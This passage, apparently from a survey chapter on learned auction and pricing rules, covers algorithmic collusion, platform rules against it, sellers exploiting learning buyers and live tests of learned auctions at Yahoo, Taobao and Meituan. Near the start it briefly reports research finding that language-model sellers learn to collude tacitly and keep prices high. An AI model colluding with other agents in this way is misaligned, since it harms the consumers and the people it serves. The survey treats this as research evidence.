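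The remedy works only if the bidding algorithms use the information to update their estimates for bids they did not make. Tacchetti and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it goes some way towards solving the problem. Adding a third bidder also raised revenue but did not eliminate collusion.

### Rules that discourage sellers from colluding

Sellers' pricing algorithms can collude by keeping prices high without communicating. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) uses the term "tacit algorithmic collusion" for a similar effect among bidders, which also arises without communication. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language-model sellers can also learn to collude at consumers' expense, so the problem is not limited to Q-learning.

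An online platform can respond to collusion by choosing which sellers to display. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, used the Stackelberg POMDP method to learn a display rule for two Q-learning sellers. The rule sets a price limit and hides any seller who charges more. In each training episode, the sellers adapted to the current rule for 50,000 rounds before the designer received a reward based on consumer surplus.

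The learned rules brought consumer surplus close to its maximum. The platform displayed both sellers, and both charged the lowest price that earned them a profit. The learned rules did much better than a rule from earlier research that displays only the cheaper seller. When the platform and sellers trained simultaneously instead, the learned rules could not beat the best hand-written one.

With a production cost of 1, a fixed price limit just above 1 stops collusion. But if the cost rises to 1.38, any seller who stays below that limit loses money. In tests with higher costs, the learned fixed limits left consumers with no surplus. Rules that varied the limit with the sellers' current prices did much better, provided the sellers had charged random prices in 40% of the reward rounds during training.

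There is less evidence that the rules work against new pricing algorithms. Brero and colleagues report that their rules are robust to different models of seller behaviour, but the sellers in that experiment were still Q-learners. The sellers used in training restarted their exploration at random times, while those used in the evaluation did not. The experiment therefore shows that the platform can learn from erratic sellers, but it did not test whether the rule works on sellers with a different algorithm.

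The later platform experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues gives some idea of what might transfer. Under the learned rule that led low-cost sellers to charge about 1.31, a seller that cut its price to 1.24 would have earned a profit of 0.133 instead of 0.152, and one that raised its price would not have been displayed. Any algorithm that looks for a better price in the current round would therefore have reason to stay at 1.31. The rule's advantage over the hand-written one is less likely to transfer, because it depended on how Q-learners explore.

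### A seller who exploits learning buyers

A designer that knows how participants learn can also exploit them. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies buyers that use *mean-based* algorithms, which almost always choose the action with the best average payoff so far. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights and EXP3.

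In the main example, scaled here to 1,200 rounds, a buyer's value for each item is 1/4 half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. She keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price would earn the seller 300. Instead, the seller gives the item away whenever she bids 1 in the first 600 rounds, then charges 1 for the rest.

- When her value is 1, she keeps bidding 1, since the price never exceeds her value.
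- When her value is 1/2, she gains 1/2 on each free item and then loses 1/2 on each paid one. Her record of bidding 1 stays positive until the last round, so she never stops.
- When her value is 1/4, she gains 1/4 on each free item and then loses 3/4 on each paid one, so she stops after round 800.

The seller sells every item in rounds 601 to 800 and half of the items after that, earning 200 + 200 = 400. The buyer still meets the definition of a no-regret learner. For example, when her value is 1/2, she ends with no surplus, the same as if she had never bought.

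The seller can earn arbitrarily close to the item's full value to the buyer, 600 in this example, by offering more options and timing the free and expensive periods more carefully. The same scheme works for any distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several mean-based buyers with values from the same distribution.

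A buyer who never bids more than her value is harder to exploit, but the seller can still do it by running a pay-your-bid auction with a reserve price that falls over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 always wins, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first 400 rounds. When her value is 1, the buyer keeps paying 1/2 to the end, because the total payoff from bidding 1/4 never catches up with the total from bidding 1/2. Revenue is 350, still above 300.

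Braverman and colleagues also constructed a learning algorithm that resists these schemes. It compares the buyer's results with what she would have earned by acting as if her value were lower. With a value of 1/2, she would see that she could have done better by stopping after round 800, as she did with a value of 1/4. A seller facing this learner can earn no more than by charging Myerson's price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. The reason is close to incentive compatibility, since a buyer who wouldn't have gained by imitating a lower value has no reason to report one. The result also holds for several buyers if they all learn this way.

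*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) set out to design such learners for auctions with several bidders, where the auctioneer can change the format every round. The problem may affect real bidders. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders' behaviour on the search engine Bing was consistent with no-regret learning, though this evidence does not show whether the bidders' algorithms were mean-based.

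A designer trained by two-level learning could find a similar scheme without being given this theory. If its simulated buyers were mean-based and its reward counted revenue during learning, giving items away and then charging high prices would bring a high reward. With real buyers who refused any price above their value, the two-price scheme would earn 150 in the example, half as much as the best fixed price. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn more generally that a designer may exploit errors in its simulated participants and fail when real people respond differently.

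### Making manipulation less profitable

One defence is to limit how much a participant's own data can change the rule. Suppose ten buyers have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller sets one price from everyone's bids. If one buyer halves her bids, the price falls only from 0.5 to 0.455. Her halved bid then meets the price only when her value is above 0.909, so her surplus falls from 0.125 to 0.045. The seller can go further and set each buyer's price from the other nine buyers' bids, so that no buyer's bids affect her own price.

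This defence fails if the buyers collude, because the price falls to 0.25 when all ten halve their bids. The defence also needs buyers with similar values. Nedelec and colleagues point out that defences of this type generally assume buyers are either similar or very numerous, but they cite a median of six participants in online advertising auctions.

Delaying updates makes some lies unprofitable. If the buyer who halves her bids discounts the future by 1% per auction, a delay of 69 auctions before the price falls is enough to cancel her gain. At a discount of 0.1%, the delay has to be ten times as long. However, delay does not deter the buyer who bids honestly above 0.5 and exaggerates her lower values, because her lie costs her nothing while the price stays at 0.5.

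A second algorithm by Amin and colleagues makes a buyer lose more by lying about her value. The seller tries every possible price during an exploration period, so a buyer who pretends to have a different value has to refuse some good offers or accept some bad ones. For the rest of the phase, the seller charges the price that did best during exploration, then starts again with a phase twice as long. Once exploration ends, the buyer has no reason to lie, because her decisions after that do not affect future prices. This requires the seller to commit to ignoring those decisions, even though they would be useful data.

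Committing to prices does not by itself protect buyers, because the seller can fix all the prices in the scheme with free items before the first round. Publishing them in advance would help only buyers whose algorithms considered future prices, and a mean-based algorithm uses only past payoffs.

Designers may also have to retrain a rule when behaviour changes, which gives participants another chance to influence it. The payment scheme Helou studied has a similar weakness, because a participant could refuse small payments during its estimation phase. Helou's assumptions rule out much of this behaviour.

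Nedelec and colleagues see their results as a reason to return to simpler and more transparent auctions, and their two-bidder case supports this. A second-price auction with no reserve earns 0.333 on average and gives bidders no learned rule to manipulate, while Myerson's auction earns only about 0.25 when one bidder has learned to exploit it.

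## What happened when learned rules were used in live markets?

The clearest evidence from live markets comes from online advertising, where platforms run huge numbers of auctions and can try a new rule on a small share of them. Some companies have used data to set only one number in a familiar auction, such as its reserve price. Others use a neural network to rank the ads or set the payments. A platform can also keep retraining its rule on new bids.

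### Reserve prices at Yahoo

Yahoo sold search advertisements through a *generalised second-price auction*, in which ads were listed in order of their bids and an advertiser paid the next bid below hers each time someone clicked on her ad. The reserve price was 10 cents for every keyword, which Yahoo had reached by experiment after starting at 1 cent in 1998.

*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes a field experiment that gave each keyword its own reserve price. The company collected several weeks of bids on 461,648 keywords. Because honest bidding is not an equilibrium of this auction, the company had to estimate bidders' values from their bids. It simulated equilibrium bidding under many possible distributions of values and chose the distribution whose simulated bids best matched each keyword's real bids. It then used Myerson's formula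 to calculate the reserve prices. The median was 20 cents, and a tenth of keywords had a calculated reserve price of 72 cents or more.

Yahoo based the reserves for a random group of keywords on these calculations and left the others at 10 cents. Revenue in the treated group rose substantially relative to the control group (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2023). The increase was largest for keywords with many searches, few bidders or a high calculated reserve, much as the theory predicts.

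Reserve prices matter more in search advertising than in an auction for one item. With six bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best reserve raises revenue from a single item by less than a third of one per cent. But a search page has several positions, and advertisers hardly compete for the lower ones. If each position gets 70% as many clicks as the one above, the same reserve raises revenue by 45%. The reserve also doesn't have to be exact. For a typical keyword with an ideal reserve of 37 cents, a reserve of 23.5 cents captured almost all the gain from raising it from 10 cents to the ideal.

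The bids came from a period when every keyword had the same reserve price, so advertisers had little reason to bid less in the hope of getting a lower reserve. They would have more reason to if a company recalculated reserve prices from their bids every month.

*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* describes an experiment at a large publisher in which reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with no reserve. That baseline was easier to beat than the one Yahoo had tuned over several years.

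### A learned ranking at Taobao

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, went further by using a neural network to rank the ads. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, called Deep Neural Auction (DNA). It keeps the basic form of the generalised second-price auction, which is easy to explain and deploy. The network scores each ad based on its bid, its predicted clicks and sales, and the other ads competing for the page. The highest-scoring ads win, and each winning advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its ad's position.

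Suppose the network scores Anna's ad at twice her bid plus 1, and the next ad has a score of 5. If Anna bids 3, her score is 7 and she wins. She pays 2, the lowest bid that would still have won. The real scoring function combines 100 such straight lines, all rising with the bid.

Taobao trained the DNA network on past auctions to maximise a weighted sum of outcomes such as revenue, clicks and sales. In early 2021 it ran a two-week test on 1% of its traffic, about a billion auctions. The test compared DNA with a hand-written score that adds up the same kinds of outcome, and with Deep GSP, an earlier Alibaba system that learns its ranking by reinforcement learning. A second test lasted nearly two months and compared DNA with a simpler auction that ranks ads by bids and predicted clicks.

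| Outcome | Deep GSP, two weeks | DNA, two weeks | DNA, nearly two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per thousand ads shown | held level | held level | +5.7% |
| Clicks per ad shown | +6.4% | +11.6% | +18.9% |
| Orders per ad shown | +6.4% | +31.3% | +14.7% |
| Value of goods sold per thousand ads shown | +2.8% | +16.2% | +14.5% |

These are large improvements for a mature advertising business. In the two-week test, each row comes from a version trained for that outcome, so no single rule achieved all three gains. The two tests also had different baselines, so we can't tell whether the advantage shrank as advertisers adapted. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error.

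Alibaba has used reinforcement learning to rank real ads, though less successfully than Deep Neural Auction (DNA). Liu and colleagues also cite proposals by Pingzhong Tang and others to set reserve prices with reinforcement learning, but report no live results for them.

### Truthful for which advertisers?

Liu and colleagues tested whether advertisers could gain by misreporting. They took 1,000 recorded page views and tried 100 random bids for each advertiser, from zero to twice her original bid. No advertiser could win a better position without exceeding her maximum price. An advertiser could reduce her payment for the same position by at most 0.04% on average when the network maximised revenue, compared with 13% if winners paid their own bids.

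This check assumes that advertisers are *value maximisers*, who want the best position they can get without exceeding a maximum price. Suppose Anna is willing to pay up to 5 per click. The top position brings 100 clicks at 4.90 each, and the second brings 70 clicks at 1 each. If Anna is a value maximiser, she takes the top position. If she wants to maximise profit, she lowers her bid to get the second position, where she earns 280 instead of 10. Taobao says its advertisers mostly try to get as many clicks or sales as possible within a budget or cost limit, which is plausible, but the 0.04% doesn't apply to advertisers who maximise profit.

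A later paper, *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes a learned auction from the Chinese delivery and local-services company Meituan. It also measures how much advertisers who maximise profit could gain by misreporting. They could gain 8.5% of their payoff under DNA and 11.4% under a hand-written score like the one Taobao used as a baseline. The data came from a different platform, but most of the gap between 0.04% and 8.5% probably comes from the different assumption about what advertisers want.

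### Learned payments at Meituan

NGA gives a neural network more control than DNA does. It arranges ads and ordinary listings together, and one of its networks sets each payment as a fraction of the bid. Training penalises regret, as in RegretNet. The live test covered 2% of traffic and compared NGA with a version of CGA, the learned auction the platform already used. Revenue per thousand ads shown rose by 1.9%, clicks by 1.6% and the conversion rate by 0.8%. The paper does not report how long the test ran.

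The offline prediction of a 2.2% revenue gain was accurate, but the prediction of a gain of about 7% in conversions was not. Part of the discrepancy in conversions may be due to the baseline, because the live version of CGA was also designed to increase orders and the offline version was not.

The Meituan team measured an average gain of 2.9% from misreporting under NGA and 3.8% under CGA. The gain was over 10% in Elahi and colleagues' synthetic tests, described earlier. None of these figures measures how much real advertisers gained.

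### Rules that keep changing

Taobao's system can process new data, retrain the network and put the new version into use in under 20 minutes. Bids are part of the training data, so an advertiser's bid today could affect her ranking tomorrow. One advertiser probably has little influence on a platform of that size, but many could use the same automated bidding service. The check with 1,000 page views cannot detect whether bids affect later rankings in this way because it keeps the network fixed.

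Advertisers had already lost trust in auctions whose rules kept changing. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, recount that sellers in second-price auctions noticed large gaps between the highest and second-highest bids, and some adopted software that adjusted reserve prices in real time. Advertisers complained that the software pushed reserves so close to the highest bid that they were in effect paying what they bid, and some suspected sellers of setting reserves after seeing the bids. This loss of trust was one reason the industry moved to first-price auctions. Kong and colleagues likewise argue that neural auctions are hard to adopt where a lot of money is at stake because they are opaque.

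### Auctions for generated content

Language models now write some of the ads that enter these auctions. *Interactor* (2026) describes one such model, which was trained by reinforcement learning to write ad descriptions for a search platform and does not change the auction's rules. It raised advertising revenue by 0.74% in a live test with over 140,000 advertisers, and it has served most of the platform's traffic since late May 2026.

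A chatbot could also sell influence over the answer itself. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) distinguishes designs where advertisers bid for a place in the answer from those where bids change the probability of each word. The evidence for learned rules here comes from simulations. Alibaba's *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the language model to balance advertisers' value against users' experience, and its designers tested it with another language model as judge. *DiffAuction* (2026), for generated images, earned more than a VCG auction in all four test settings, but the tests used invented values and two or three bidders who bid honestly.

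### Why a live test can mislead

Companies usually evaluate a new rule with an *A/B test*, which randomly applies the new rule to some cases and the old one to the rest. This works well for a change that only users notice, but an auction test is harder to interpret because the same advertisers often bid under both rules.

Suppose a platform sells ads to two advertisers with values uniform between 0 and 1. It uses second-price auctions without a reserve and tries a pay-your-bid rule on 1% of page views. The advertisers can't tell which rule applies to a page view, so they bid the same under both. In equilibrium, each bids only about 1% less than her value, because bidding much lower would make her lose profitable auctions under the old rule. Revenue averages 0.66 under the new rule and 0.33 under the old one, so the new rule seems to double revenue. If the platform then adopts it everywhere,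 the advertisers will bid half their values and revenue will be 0.33, the same as before the test.

A longer test of this kind would still wrongly show that the new rule doubles revenue. When a fraction q of auctions uses the new rule, an advertiser with value v bids v/(1 + q), which lowers revenue under both rules by the same proportion. With q = 0.5, revenue is 0.44 under the new rule and 0.22 under the old one.

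The bias was probably much smaller at Taobao, where winners don't pay their full bids. But Taobao's two-week test covered only 1% of traffic, and Meituan's covered only 2%. If the same advertisers also bid in the remaining auctions, they had little reason to change their behaviour.

*A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) examines the alternative of applying the new rule to only some bidders. A treated bidder then meets the rule in every auction, so she has more reason to respond. But the test can make a good reserve look harmful. In the earlier example with two uniform bidders, a reserve of 0.5 raises revenue from 0.333 to 0.417 when both face it. When only one bidder faces it, revenue falls to 0.292, because the auction discards her bid if it is below 0.5 and the other bidder gets the item for nothing. A company that treated half its bidders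 would see a 12.5% loss and might abandon a rule that raises revenue by 25%.

They also describe a version that avoids this problem by finding the highest bidder first and only then applying her reserve. Treating one of the two bidders then gives revenue of 0.375, exactly halfway between the revenues under the old and new rules. But the item stays unsold when the highest bidder bids below her reserve, even if someone else would have met theirs.

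### How long advertisers take to adapt

Advertisers also need time to respond when a rule applies to all their auctions. Goke and colleagues studied publishers on the advertising exchange Xandr that switched from second-price to first-price auctions in four waves between 2017 and 2020. They compared these publishers' prices with prices at publishers that did not switch at the same time. The first-price rule was not learned by an algorithm, but the switches show how quickly real bidders adjust to a new rule.

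The average price of an ad rose by 25–70% after the switches. In the three later waves, the increase tended to fade over the next 30 to 60 days, which suggests that many advertisers at first kept bidding almost as they had under the old rule. A two-week test would have missed most of this adjustment. The estimated fade varies with the statistical method, however, and one method showed no significant initial jump in the last wave. A separate study by Alcobendas and Zeithammer, which Goke and colleagues cite, found that three months after a switch, about half the ads it analysed were still attracting bids that were too high.

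Advertisers also adapted at different speeds. In three of the four waves, prices rose less for those using Xandr's own bidding algorithm than for the others. As more advertisers adopt good bidding software, they may adjust faster, and the initial gains from a new rule may disappear sooner.

### What a longer test would need

A better test would assign each rule to whole markets, such as keywords, publishers or regions, that have few advertisers in common. Yahoo's experiment came close, because advertisers could set a different bid for each keyword. Shared budgets can still distort the result. If an advertiser spends more on keywords under the new rule and has less left for the rest, revenue in the control group falls and the new rule looks better than it is.

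The test should run for several months, and longer if bids are still changing. If the platform normally retrains its rule, it should keep doing so during the test, using only data from the markets where that rule applies. Otherwise, bids made under the old rule would help shape the new one, and advertisers would have less influence over it than after a full launch.

Platforms would also have to publish more. Employees of Alibaba and Meituan co-wrote the papers on their companies' auctions, and both papers rescale figures, Meituan's for commercial confidentiality. Companies have little reason to publish failed tests, so the published gains are probably larger than typical. Reports on bids, advertisers' profits and how many advertisers leave would show whether higher revenue came from better matching of ads to users or from advertisers who had not yet adjusted. Goke and colleagues got their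 data from Xandr and still published mixed results, so outside researchers can do some of this work.

### Taxes and benefits

There is no comparable field evidence for taxes or benefits. None of the tax studies described earlier reports that a government has adopted a rule found by two-level learning. The chapter on real-world uses of reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* has sections on recommendations, advertising, marketplaces, pricing and inventory, but none on taxes or benefits. This is only weak evidence that no government has used such a rule, because the survey could have left one out.

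A live test would also be harder for a government to run than for an advertising platform. Applying a new tax to a random 1% of each person's income wouldn't show how people would respond if it covered everything they earned. So the government would have to tax whole towns or regions differently, possibly for years, and some people would move between them.
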